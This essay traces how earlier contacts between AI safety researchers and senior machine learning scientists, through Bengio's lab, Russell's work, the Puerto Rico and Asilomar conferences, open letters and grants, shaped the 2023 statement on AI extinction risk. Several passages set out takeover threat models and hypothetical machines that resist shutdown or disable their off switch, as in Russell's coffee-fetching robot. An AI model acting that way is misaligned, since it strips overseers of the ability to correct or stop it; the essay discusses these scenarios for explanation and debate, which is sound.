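# How earlier academic ties helped produce the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk

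## The 2023 statement and the question of what made it possible

The Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence declaration about artificial intelligence (AI) that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." More than 350 researchers, engineers and executives had signed it by the day of release, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) in the New York Times and Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

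The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement came six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In those months the publicly stated views of senior scientists, company leaders and senior officials changed a great deal. In April, *Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023), a comment piece for New Scientist, described a White House press secretary who could not help laughing when a reporter asked whether AI might kill everyone on Earth. Asked about the extinction statement a few weeks later, she answered that the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. Her laughter is weak evidence of her considered view, but few politicians or scientists would have predicted the second answer a year earlier. People disagree about why the change came so fast. Some credit the new AI systems, while others credit a decade of acquaintance between the scientists who signed and the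 much smaller group who had been worrying all along.

### Who signed, and what they signed

The organisers deliberately kept the statement to one short sentence. The German broadcaster DW's report *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that it doesn't describe the risks or estimate their severity. It also gives no date and proposes no policy. Signatories committed only to the view that this danger is the same kind of public issue as pandemics and nuclear war, so they could sign whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in two.

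The heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also highlights signatories who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, as well as Ilya Sutskever and David Silver, scientists behind the GPT language models and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed, but no leader of Meta did. Signatories from outside computing included professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. The center confirmed signatories by email or through personal contact.

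The Center for AI Safety's web page for the *Statement on AI Risk* gives each signatory one of two labels. Of the first fifty people listed, 29 are "AI Scientists" and 21 are "Other Notable Figures", a group that includes Altman, Bill Gates and the climate writer Bill McKibben. The page has changed since 30 May 2023. It lists two signatories as co-founders of xAI, which Elon Musk announced only in July of that year, so identifying the first signatories requires the press release and news reports from the time.

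On the same page, the center explains that it gathered names because people found it hard to voice worries about the most severe risks, and it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared them. Common knowledge, in the technical sense, means that everyone knows something, knows that others know it, and so on.

### Deep learning and the risk of extinction

In machine learning, programmers write a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a program until its outputs fit a large body of examples, instead of writing out the rules for a task themselves. Deep learning is machine learning with artificial neural networks that have many layers of simple units, each layer working on the output of the one before. In his memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, David Krueger, the machine learning researcher who proposed the extinction statement, attributes deep learning's success to how these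 networks represent data. A network can use one unit for each attribute instead of one for each combination of attributes, so ten yes-or-no attributes take ten units rather than 1,024. Later layers build on earlier ones, so that edges in a picture combine into objects. Training finds these representations, because nobody knows how to program the right ones by hand.

When Krueger was an undergraduate in 2009, a professor told his summer programme that neural networks did not work, which was then the conventional wisdom. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won the most competitive image-recognition contest with a neural network called AlexNet, and the rest of the field began to adopt the approach. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. SiliconANGLE (2025) calls the prize the most prestigious in computer science,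 and journalists in 2023 rarely mentioned Hinton or Bengio without it. ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 are large language models, neural networks that produce text a piece at a time after training on enormous amounts of writing. So two of the three laureates, Hinton and Bengio, were warning about technology that grew out of their own work. The prize honours skill at building networks, which is different from skill at forecasting what they will do to humanity.

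Extinction risk from AI is the chance that AI systems kill every human being. Krueger later explained the argument in plain terms to a committee of Canada's House of Commons, saying that AI companies are trying to build superintelligent systems, which would be much smarter than people at everything people do. Nobody knows how to control such a system, because engineers grow a neural network by training it and do not understand the result. Tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Developers therefore try to give systems suitable goals, but they can do this only approximately. A small error might then lead a superintelligent system to take the resources people need to survive and use them for its own ends. Krueger also described a slower route, in which companies keep control at first, machines replace workers throughout the economy, and people hand over political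 power to systems that make decisions too quickly for anyone to follow.

Other signatories had different dangers in mind. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, sent reporters a list that Bova summarised for Entrepreneur: biological weapons deadlier than natural pandemics, misinformation on a global scale, and a dependence on AI so deep that people could not simply switch it off. Some sceptics told reporters that the technology was too immature to pose an existential threat, and that biased and incorrect answers from current systems deserved attention first.

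### The people and the two organisations

Hinton is an emeritus professor at Toronto who also worked at Google until May 2023. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. According to the Center for AI Safety, they were the two most cited computer scientists in the world when they signed. Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig. He had been warning publicly about loss of control since the mid-2010s, including in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

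Hendrycks received his doctorate from Berkeley in 2022 and works on the safety of machine learning systems. Krueger was an assistant professor at Cambridge in 2023 and had trained under Bengio in Montreal. Max Tegmark is a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who turned to campaigning about large-scale risks from technology. Russell, Hendrycks, Krueger and Tegmark are all safety researchers in the broad sense that they worked before 2023 on preventing severe harm or loss of human control from advanced AI.

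Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, describes itself on its *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* page as a research and field-building nonprofit. Field-building is deliberate work to bring people, money and academic standing into a research area. The center runs a computing cluster and an introductory course on AI safety, and advocates for safety standards.

Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, is older. He founded it in March 2014 with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, physicist Anthony Aguirre, DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. All five still sit on the board, with Tegmark as chair and Aguirre as president, according to the institute's *Our people* page. The institute makes grants, holds conferences, lobbies governments and publishes open letters. Some people have ties to both organisations. Krakovna's name, for example, appears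 in a longer saved copy of the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories.

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a stronger model |
| 22 March 2023 | Date on the Future of Life Institute's pause letter |
| 1 May 2023 | The New York Times reports that Hinton has left Google |
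| 16 May 2023 | Altman asks a US Senate subcommittee for regulation |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |

OpenAI's own staff did not expect the first of these events. Some of them bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users within five days, according to an account quoted in Willison (2023). At least part of what astonished the public in December 2022 was already months old. OpenAI (2022) built ChatGPT by further training a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished its main training early that year. Human trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to adjust the model. ChatGPT was new partly because anyone could now talk to the model for free.

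The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared about a week after GPT-4. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed by the time newspapers reported the letter, and the Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Roose noted that few signatories came from the leading labs. Hinton left Google in May so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and the extinction statement appeared four weeks after the news of his departure.

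### Two explanations and what each predicts

According to the capability explanation, elite opinion shifted because ChatGPT, GPT-4 and similar systems surprised people, regardless of whom they knew. Some signatories' own words fit this explanation well. Bengio, for example, later described his public stand in 2023 as a warning about the "unprecedented capabilities" of powerful AI systems.

If that is the whole story, researchers who understood language models well enough to be startled by GPT-4 should have signed at similar rates whether or not they had ever met a safety researcher. Hardly any eminent scientists should have endorsed talk of extinction before November 2022, and many should have done so soon afterwards, in places with no connection to one another.

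The ties explanation is that elite opinion moved quickly because safety researchers had already built contacts and credibility. Earlier ties are links from before ChatGPT's release between safety researchers and other AI scientists, such as supervision, co-authorship, shared conferences, grants or joint signatures. If so, of two equally eminent scientists who knew the new systems equally well, the one with earlier ties should have been more likely to sign. The first signatories should have been close to the organisers, and later signatories close to the first. Signatures should also have come in quickly, because the organisers could write to people who already knew and trusted them.

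Each account has a hole in it. Earlier ties cannot pick out the year. Most of the acquaintances that mattered in May 2023 existed in 2019, and no such statement appeared then, so a defender of the ties explanation has to grant that something else pulled the trigger. The capability explanation, for its part, cannot easily handle disagreement among people who saw the same evidence. LeCun knew the technology as well as Hinton and Bengio did, and he had not signed when the statement came out. (He is an awkward case for the ties explanation as well, since he had attended a Future of Life Institute conference in 2017.)

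Three chief executives signed the extinction statement in May 2023, though their labs had mostly stayed away from the pause letter in March. No system clearly stronger than GPT-4 came out in between, so surprise at new systems does not explain the difference. Earlier academic ties do not necessarily explain it either. The statement's milder wording may be enough alone, since a chief executive can call a risk a global priority without stopping anything.

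A combination of the two accounts is more plausible than either alone. On this view, the new systems determined when the statement appeared, and the earlier ties affected how many people signed and how fast. The dispute is then about how much each contributed, which is hard to measure partly because elite opinion consists of what people say in public. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. These leaders added to the shift without changing their minds, and the question about them is why they decided to speak publicly.

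The other difficulty is selection. A scientist who already suspected in 2015 that AI might be dangerous was more likely to accept an invitation to a conference on the subject, and more likely to sign a statement in 2023. That alone could produce a strong correlation between ties and signatures. Ties that arose for unrelated reasons are better evidence, and the link between Krueger and Bengio is one of the better examples, at least from Bengio's side. Krueger went to Montreal in 2013 for a master's degree in deep learning, and by his own account said little about extinction until he had settled in. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio says he had been interested in the topic for about a decade, roughly as long as he had known Krueger.

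Even this tie began with a surprise about capabilities. In late 2012 Krueger, undecided about graduate school, watched Hinton's online lectures on neural networks, which included a demonstration of a network that wrote text one character at a time. The text rambled, but it included plausible new words. Krueger had assumed that human-level AI was at least a century away, but after the course he thought it was more like a couple of decades.

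## How safety researchers and senior scientists came to know each other before 2023

In the decade before ChatGPT, safety researchers came to know senior machine learning scientists by studying with them, attending the same small private conferences, signing the same cautious letters and receiving the same grants. Some scientists had more contact than others. Bengio argued with one of his own students for weeks, while Hinton signed one mild letter and apparently stayed away from the conferences.

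### The argument in Bengio's laboratory

When Krueger joined Bengio's group in 2013, he wondered whether experts in deep learning had good reasons not to worry about extinction, looked forward to machines replacing humanity, or had not thought about it. He found that most had not thought about it, though a few did look forward to being replaced.

The subject first came up over drinks, when a labmate asked what would happen once somebody built superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth" and that what happened after that was hard to predict. He tried to explain that such a system would probably want to spread through the universe as fast as it could, and would have the technology to turn the Earth and everyone on it into something more useful to it. His colleagues looked at him as if he were crazy and seemed surprised that another researcher had any view on the matter.

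In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI would come to far exceed human intelligence and would then probably wipe people out. Newspapers carried a simplified version of his argument. According to Krueger, nearly all AI researchers found the coverage ignorant and discussed the idea only because they felt they had to defend their field.

Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, thought worries about AI risk came from people reading too much science fiction. He played down these worries on Radio-Canada and sent the broadcast to his group's mailing list, along with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 open letter on research priorities for robust and beneficial AI.

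Krueger replied immediately that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. He complained that the research document attached to the letter lacked urgency, and he suspected that its drafters had toned it down to win wider support. He wanted the field to refocus on the risks, but he thought political change mattered even more, because competition would push companies and countries to use powerful systems regardless of the long-term danger.

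He also copied out the document's passage on machines that resist being switched off. A system that picks whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being shut down or having its goals changed, since either could stop it from finishing the task. Researchers call a system without this tendency "corrigible", and Krueger pointed out that the people working on corrigibility admitted they had no fully satisfactory design.

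Krueger wrote 21 of the email thread's 66 replies, Bengio wrote 11, and other people wrote the remaining 34. So a good part of one of the world's leading deep learning groups was reading or writing about extinction risk in early 2015. The argument also continued in person over some weeks or months. Krueger most vividly remembers Bengio objecting that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent.

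This account comes entirely from Krueger, who wrote it about a decade later, when Bengio had come to agree with him. He has an obvious interest in the story, but he reproduces his own email at length, including a suggestion that humanity "could start with world peace", and does not claim to have won the argument. Bengio did not change his public position for years. But he had heard the case in detail from someone whose technical training he was supervising. Krueger, for his part, had learned that he could disagree with Bengio 21 times in front of the whole group and remain in the field.

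*Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017) suggests that the thread affected Bengio less than Krueger. In January 2017, two years after Bengio wrote those 11 emails, Ariel Conn, who worked on the Future of Life Institute's conferences, said to him that he had not been thinking much about AI safety before that month's meeting. "True," he answered, adding that safety researchers were not a community he had really known. Perhaps he had moved on, or perhaps he did not count a quarrel with a student as contact with a research field. The second explanation would fit his praise in the same interview for the "interesting technical things" he had heard, especially Stuart Russell's proposals.

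### Stuart Russell

Russell could get the attention of researchers who would not have listened to a master's student. More than 1,500 universities in 135 countries have used his textbook, so a large share of working AI researchers had learned or taught from it. When he began to express concern in public, colleagues could not easily dismiss his concerns as ignorance of the subject.

In April 2014, before Bostrom's book came out, Russell published an article with Tegmark and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek about complacency over superintelligent machines. He joined the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board that year. He, Tegmark and the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey then wrote the research document that Krueger and Bengio argued about.

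Russell also offered a research programme. AI researchers had traditionally tried to build machines that achieve whatever objective people give them. In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that this is a mistake, because people cannot write down everything they care about, and a very capable machine will pursue the written objective at the expense of whatever they left out. He would instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to let someone switch it off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that the machine was about to do something the person didn't want.

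This gave machine learning researchers a mathematical problem to work on, whereas Bostrom had mostly warned them of a danger. In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley with seven other principal investigators, including the robotics researchers Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. Doctoral students could now study how to control advanced AI in one of the strongest computer science departments in the world.

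Bengio heard Russell speak at the 2017 conference and told Conn that the proposals were "pretty well thought out" and "pretty inspiring". According to *Doom, Inc* (Brownell 2023), an investigation for the Canadian business outlet The Logic, he later described *Human Compatible* as a turning point in his awareness that humanity might lose control of superhuman AI. The book appeared three years before ChatGPT, which is good evidence that something other than new products influenced Bengio. Anyone could read the book without knowing Russell, but Bengio had met him and admired his talk, so he had more reason than most deep learning researchers to take it seriously.

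Russell and LeCun, by contrast, failed to persuade each other when they argued on Facebook in the autumn of 2019. They debated, with Bengio joining in, whether a machine with a harmless goal would resist being switched off. Russell gave the example of a robot that would disable its off switch so that it could fetch coffee, even though nobody had given it a survival instinct. LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build a very capable machine without safeguards in its objective. They disagreed partly because Russell expected engineers to miss things, while LeCun expected them to notice and repair their mistakes in time.

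### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute was less than a year old when it held its first conference, in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's programme, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), lists a scientific organising committee of eleven, including Russell, Tegmark, Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought a year earlier. Jaan Tallinn helped pay for the event, as did the institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research group he had co-founded.

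The organisers kept journalists out and promised that nobody would share a participant's words without permission. The programme left more than two hours free after lunch on each of the two full days for "free play" and breakout sessions on the beach. Someone at DeepMind or Google who had private doubts about where the work was heading could raise them there with little risk.

Much of the timetable did not concern extinction. One session covered the labour market, and another the law on self-driving cars and military systems. On the opening morning Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error), spoke on how and when people would create human-level AI, and Russell then spoke on the long-term future. The session closest to Bostrom's book was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is a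 runaway process in which an AI system improves its own design and each improved version makes further improvements. Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk were among the speakers. The panel afterwards included Shane Legg of DeepMind and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose writing on the dangers of superintelligence most academics had ignored.

The future Turing laureates Bengio, Hinton and LeCun did not attend the meeting, so it cannot have introduced them to safety researchers. None of them appears in the participants' biographies, which the institute collected in *The Future of AI* (2015), or among the 79 people named under the group photograph. The attendee most closely connected to Hinton was Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, who had written his doctorate under Hinton and started a company with him.

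The meeting brought safety researchers together with people who ran companies. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sat on the committee with Tegmark and Russell eight years before he signed the extinction statement. Graduate students also attended, including Paul Christiano of Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford. Steinhardt later became a professor at Berkeley and one of Hendrycks's doctoral advisers. Howie Lempel attended from the Open Philanthropy Project, which was still investigating whether to fund work on global catastrophic risks.

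### The 2015 open letter

The institute circulated a draft letter to the people who came to Puerto Rico and published it about a week later. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Many of the signatories it names had just been in San Juan: Russell, the DeepMind founders, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, and Tom Dietterich, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

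After that the list grew quickly. The association reprinted the letter in its publication AI Magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the editor noted that nearly 7,000 people had signed by press time, including many of the association's Fellows. The count eventually passed 11,000. The Future of Life Institute's page for the letter, published under the same title (2015), lists LeCun, Hinton and Bengio among the prominent signatories. Sutskever and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, also signed.

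Bengio therefore signed the letter and also sent his students an article against it. The list of signatures isn't dated, so he may have signed before or after he sent the article. He may also have seen no conflict, because the letter is so mild that a person could dislike everything journalists wrote about it and still agree with every sentence in it.

The signatories state that AI research is progressing steadily and that its effect on society will probably grow. They write that the benefits could be huge and that an end to disease and poverty is "not unfathomable". They recommend more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and their strongest warning is about avoiding "potential pitfalls". The letter does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which few computer scientists would dispute.

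The attached research document is darker than the letter. Besides the passage about resisting shutdown, it ends with Horvitz's questions about whether people might one day lose control to superintelligent machines that act against human wishes, and what research could prevent this. But the signatories endorsed the letter, and they referred to the document only for examples of useful research. Krueger was probably right that the drafters had chosen caution to gain support. The signatories included both people who considered superintelligence a grave danger and people like Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who felt that one-sided press coverage of the risks was maligning the field. Tegmark had been looking for common ground between these two groups.

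Hinton and LeCun's signatures on the 2015 letter show that they thought research on reliable AI was worthwhile, but the signatures are poor evidence of what anyone believed about extinction. The letter did more to make the subject reputable. Francesca Rossi, then president of one of the field's main international conferences, wanted everybody to know that AI researchers were thinking seriously about these concerns. The Center for AI Safety gave a similar reason for its 2023 statement. In his email to Bengio's group, Krueger could already describe the risks of very advanced AI as a subject "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field", and he could point to the letter's signatories as support.

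### Asilomar, January 2017

The institute held its second conference at Asilomar, California, from 5 to 8 January 2017, and this time Bengio and LeCun attended. According to the schedule in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), Bengio spoke on the first morning, two places before Russell. LeCun spoke the next day, then joined Bengio, Hassabis and Dragan on a panel about whether and how anyone would create human-level AI. The schedule and photograph captions name many people, but not Hinton.

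| | Puerto Rico meeting, 2015 | 2015 open letter | Asilomar meeting, 2017 | Asilomar principles, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Absent | Signed | Talk and panel | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Absent | Signed | Not named | Not listed among notable signatories |
| Yann LeCun | Absent | Signed | Talk and panel | Signed |

On this record, LeCun was as close to the Future of Life Institute as Bengio was, and Hinton was the most distant of the three. Nobody could have used it to predict which two would sign the extinction statement. The record is more informative about the heads of companies. All three chief executives who would endorse the statement in 2023 had attended the same safety conference six years earlier. Sam Altman sat on a panel about AI and law, Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI) sat on two about technical safety research, and Hassabis spoke. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell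 also attended, as did some sceptics.

Bengio's interview is the best evidence of how such a meeting affected a senior scientist. Concern about loss of control was only one of several things he took from it. He particularly enjoyed the economists. A talk on military uses of AI alarmed him, because he had not realised how much armed forces were already obscuring AI's role in weapons. He thought the conference had paid too little attention to deliberate misuse, since most speakers, including Russell, worried about systems that fail to do what their makers meant. He told Conn that the debates about safe AI had given him ideas and left a strong impression. This may have been politeness, since Conn was interviewing him for the host's website, but he also named the speakers he liked and said where he disagreed.

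The meeting also produced the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles on research culture, ethics and "longer-term issues" that 5,720 people eventually signed. Most are about as contentious as the 2015 open letter, such as the principles that AI should benefit as many people as possible and that developers should not cut corners on safety. The list goes further in Principle 21, under which people must plan for and mitigate the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", with an effort "commensurate with their expected impact".

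More than five years before ChatGPT, Bengio and LeCun had both endorsed a sentence about reducing existential risks, which include human extinction. This is only weak evidence against the capability explanation, because the principle is one of 23 and its last clause lets each signatory decide how much effort the risk deserves. A scientist who thinks the expected impact is close to zero could sign it and still see little need to act. Sceptics could also accept Principle 19, which notes the lack of consensus and commits signatories only to avoiding strong assumptions about how capable AI could become.

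Bengio told Conn that he had signed the principles without agreeing with every phrase, because he liked the idea of a collective statement and thought researchers had an authority they "should be using". He would have softened principle 10, under which designers should assure that highly autonomous systems share human values. He thought this might be impossible to assure, and that "we'll do our best" would have been more accurate. Since he already regarded imperfect joint statements as a duty in 2017, he was a good person to approach in 2023, whatever he then believed about extinction.

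The principles also drew criticism because of who had signed them. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan single them out from the many industry-driven codes of AI ethics because so many of the signatories were wealthy and powerful, and they use the history of biotechnology to show the limits of the approach. The choice of Asilomar was deliberate, since biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA. Admirers of that meeting remember it as scientists acting responsibly before governments forced them to, but it can also be seen as a small group of experts deciding a public question among themselves. The Future of Life Institute's guest list is open to the same complaint, because it included the founders of DeepMind, a co-founder of Google and an actor, but gave much less representation to people affected by the technology.

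### Grants and field-building

The 2017 Asilomar conference was partly a gathering of grant holders. In January 2015, just after the open letter, Musk had promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, and the institute ran a grant competition. It held a two-day workshop for the winners before the conference opened. Conn's schedule lists talks by 25 grant winners.

Some of them came from organisations already dedicated to studying AI risk, but many did not. Dietterich, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, Bart Selman of Cornell and Moshe Vardi of Rice were computer scientists who had made their names on other subjects. Their topics at the workshop included how a system can recognise its own uncertainty and how engineers can verify that a program behaves as intended. Both were established questions in computer science long before anyone connected them with extinction. Russell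 spoke on value learning, the attempt to have machines infer what people want. The two-day workshop brought these professors together with Yudkowsky, who sat on a panel about what could go wrong with very general AI, and with younger safety researchers such as Christiano and Jan Leike.

A grant creates a more durable tie for a professor than a signature does, because the holder has to report on the work, hires students to do it, and is invited to meet the other holders. Bengio told Conn that the Asilomar meeting had been useful to him "in the context of doing this grant", but did not say which grant he meant. If it came from a funder of AI safety, Bengio received the money before he knew the people in the field, and got to know them because of it.

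The other large source of money was Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It helped sponsor the Asilomar conference. Brownell found that it had also funded the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and Russell's centre at Berkeley, given $30 million to OpenAI, and made at least six grants to researchers at Canadian universities and institutions for work on AI ethics and alignment with human values. Open Philanthropy has close links to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use their money and careers to do the most good. By the early 2020s, many of them had concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was one of the best ways to do that.

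Funders in the same circles also made smaller grants. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, gave Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, a former Green Party candidate, two grants of US$87,000 and US$17,000. The grants went to him personally, but they helped him start AI Governance and Safety Canada, which campaigns in Ottawa.

The Center for AI Safety came late to this work. Its 2022 workshops, courses and fellowships mainly brought new people into safety research, few of whom would have had any influence over a Turing laureate a year later. These programs may also have helped the center by making its name familiar to machine learning researchers by the time Hendrycks needed signatures. The center was connected to the most senior scientists mostly through individuals, and several of those connections were older than the center.

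### The complaint about the money

Brownell published her investigation in November 2023, six months after the extinction statement. She describes that year's prominent letters as part of a "coordinated and well-funded" effort to convince lawmakers and the public that AI threatens human existence. Her critics make two charges, and the evidence for each is different.

Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning professor at New York University, told her that abundant money from effective altruist organisations was affecting which junior researchers entered the field and what they worked on, though he said only that junior faculty had "probably" been influenced "somewhat". "Academics are always craving funding," he said. Cho had been a postdoctoral researcher in Bengio's group around the time of the email thread.

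Cho was almost certainly right that field-building grants changed what researchers worked on, since that is their purpose. All large funders of science have this effect, including armies and advertising companies. Bengio complained to Conn in 2017 that the technology industry had steered most machine learning research towards better phones, search engines and advertising. It is harder to tell whether the grants also led people to profess a belief in extinction risk because their salaries depended on it. Cho gave no figures on this, and simple comparisons are again hard to interpret because people who already held the belief may have chosen the field. Krueger, for one, entered it when there was little money for someone with his concerns.

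Sutton made the charge of coordination most forcefully, calling the letters "a concerted effort in a very deliberate way to change the Overton window", the range of views people can express in public without seeming extreme. He had refused Bengio's request to sign the pause letter. Sutton was familiar with the safety community and its arguments. He had spoken in Puerto Rico and appears in the Asilomar photograph, and he had read Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark without finding an argument he thought plausible. His description is hard to fault, because organising an open letter means coordinating people, and the Center for AI Safety stated openly that it wanted to make such worries easier to voice. Sutton objected mainly because he saw the letters as manipulation rather than reasoned argument.

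Bengio told Brownell by email that he had no affiliation with the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety and did not consider himself an effective altruist. He wrote that he signed and promoted letters on AI risk to protect democracy and humanity from both immediate and potential threats. He didn't directly answer her question about whether effective altruism's ideas had influenced him. His denial is consistent with everything above, because a scientist can speak at an institute's conference, sign its principles and supervise one of its allies without belonging to it. These connections still matter, since the explanation based on earlier ties requires only that Bengio knew these people and had some reason to trust them.

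Anthony Aguirre replied for the Future of Life Institute that it was not affiliated with effective altruism and had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020. The institute had helped promote the extinction statement, he wrote, because the statement reflected a goal the two organisations shared. His reply answers a suspicion that Open Philanthropy was paying for the institute's campaigns in 2023. It doesn't cover the earlier period, when Open Philanthropy's money helped bring Bengio, LeCun and the future signatories from the companies to Asilomar. Brownell's evidence of common funders is also a reason not to treat the pause letter and the extinction statement as fully independent warnings.

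L'Allié, who had taken the money, laughed when Brownell asked him about the critics. He thought it was fair to question people's motives, but said the effective altruists he had met were mostly "well-meaning nerds". His good opinion of his funders is weak evidence. Funding is a less convincing explanation in Hinton's case, since Google had employed him throughout the decade and he didn't need a grant.

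## Why Bengio and Hinton changed their public positions

Bengio and Hinton both say that new AI systems changed their minds. Their earlier statements mostly support this. Before ChatGPT existed, each man had already accepted part of the case for worry but did not think the matter was urgent. By early 2022 Bengio was confident that people could build machines smarter than themselves, and Hinton had told a reporter in 2015 that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.

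### Bengio before ChatGPT

In January 2016, a year after the email thread with Krueger, Bengio thought some people were "grossly overestimating" progress in AI. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, an interview for MIT Technology Review, Knight (2016) asked him whether an AI system might start improving itself and become hard to control. Bengio replied that learning programs do improve themselves, but very slowly, from millions of examples and in very specialised ways. He said he used to think the field should call itself "artificial stupidity". He agreed that people should discuss the eventual consequences, but he worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over.

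A year later Bengio went to Asilomar, admired Russell's talk and signed a principle about existential risks, but his public answers did not change. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, Ford (2018) asked him about the warnings from Musk and Hawking. Bengio answered, "I'm not concerned about these things," though he thought it was fine for some people to study them. He called the scenarios "science fiction" and incompatible with the way researchers built AI, and he suspected that they drew attention away from killer robots and political advertising. By then he had had three years of contact with safety researchers without changing his public position. This counts against the simplest version of the ties explanation, in which such contact wins people over.

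Bengio's position had shifted somewhat by early 2022, when he wrote a blog post, *Superintelligence*, objecting to an article in the Montreal newspaper La Presse about machines a billion times smarter than the brain. He compared people who announce dates for such machines to Nostradamus, and wrote that the best researchers could not seriously make these predictions outside a science fiction film. But he no longer dismissed the idea of AI smarter than people. He argued that brains are machines and that computers can have more data and memory and fewer biases, so people will be able to build AI that is smarter than they are. He doubted only that it could be wildly smarter, because many computing problems become exponentially harder as they grow. Since nobody knew how fast progress would come, he wanted governments to start regulating powerful tools right away.

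The post discusses people who misuse AI but not AI that escapes human control. Still, Bengio used much of the same reasoning in 2023: smarter machines are possible, nobody can say when they will arrive, and governments should therefore prepare early.

Between the 2018 interview and the 2022 post, Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible*, which he reviewed before publication. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay published on 12 August 2023, he says that the book "increased my awareness of a possible existential risk". Brownell's summary of the essay calls the book a "turning point" in his awareness, which is stronger than what he wrote. He understood Russell's arguments intellectually but had not absorbed what they meant for his own career. He still believed that AI research was good for science and society, and that existential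 dangers would matter only in a distant future. The book may have led him to stop treating superintelligence as fiction, but four years of progress in AI could have done the same.

### Bengio in 2023

Bengio took months to change his view of ChatGPT, though accounts of his first reaction differ. He writes that he immediately looked for its failures when it came out. He found some incoherent answers and took them as a sign that the system was still far from deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call "system 2" thinking. Within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. ChatGPT had more or less mastered language, which he had not expected, and it could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning. According to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he had a "visceral" reaction on encountering the chatbot and took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. Later, in Research Money's *AI development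 is like speeding in a car*, he dates the start of the change to around January 2023.

GPT-4 affected Bengio for a more technical reason. It reasoned noticeably better than ChatGPT, yet he thought OpenAI had probably changed nothing fundamental and had mainly used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. He had also spent over two years on a new way of training large networks that might give them the deliberate reasoning they still lacked. If scale had already achieved so much, and his own laboratory might be working on the missing part, human-level AI could be much closer than he had assumed.

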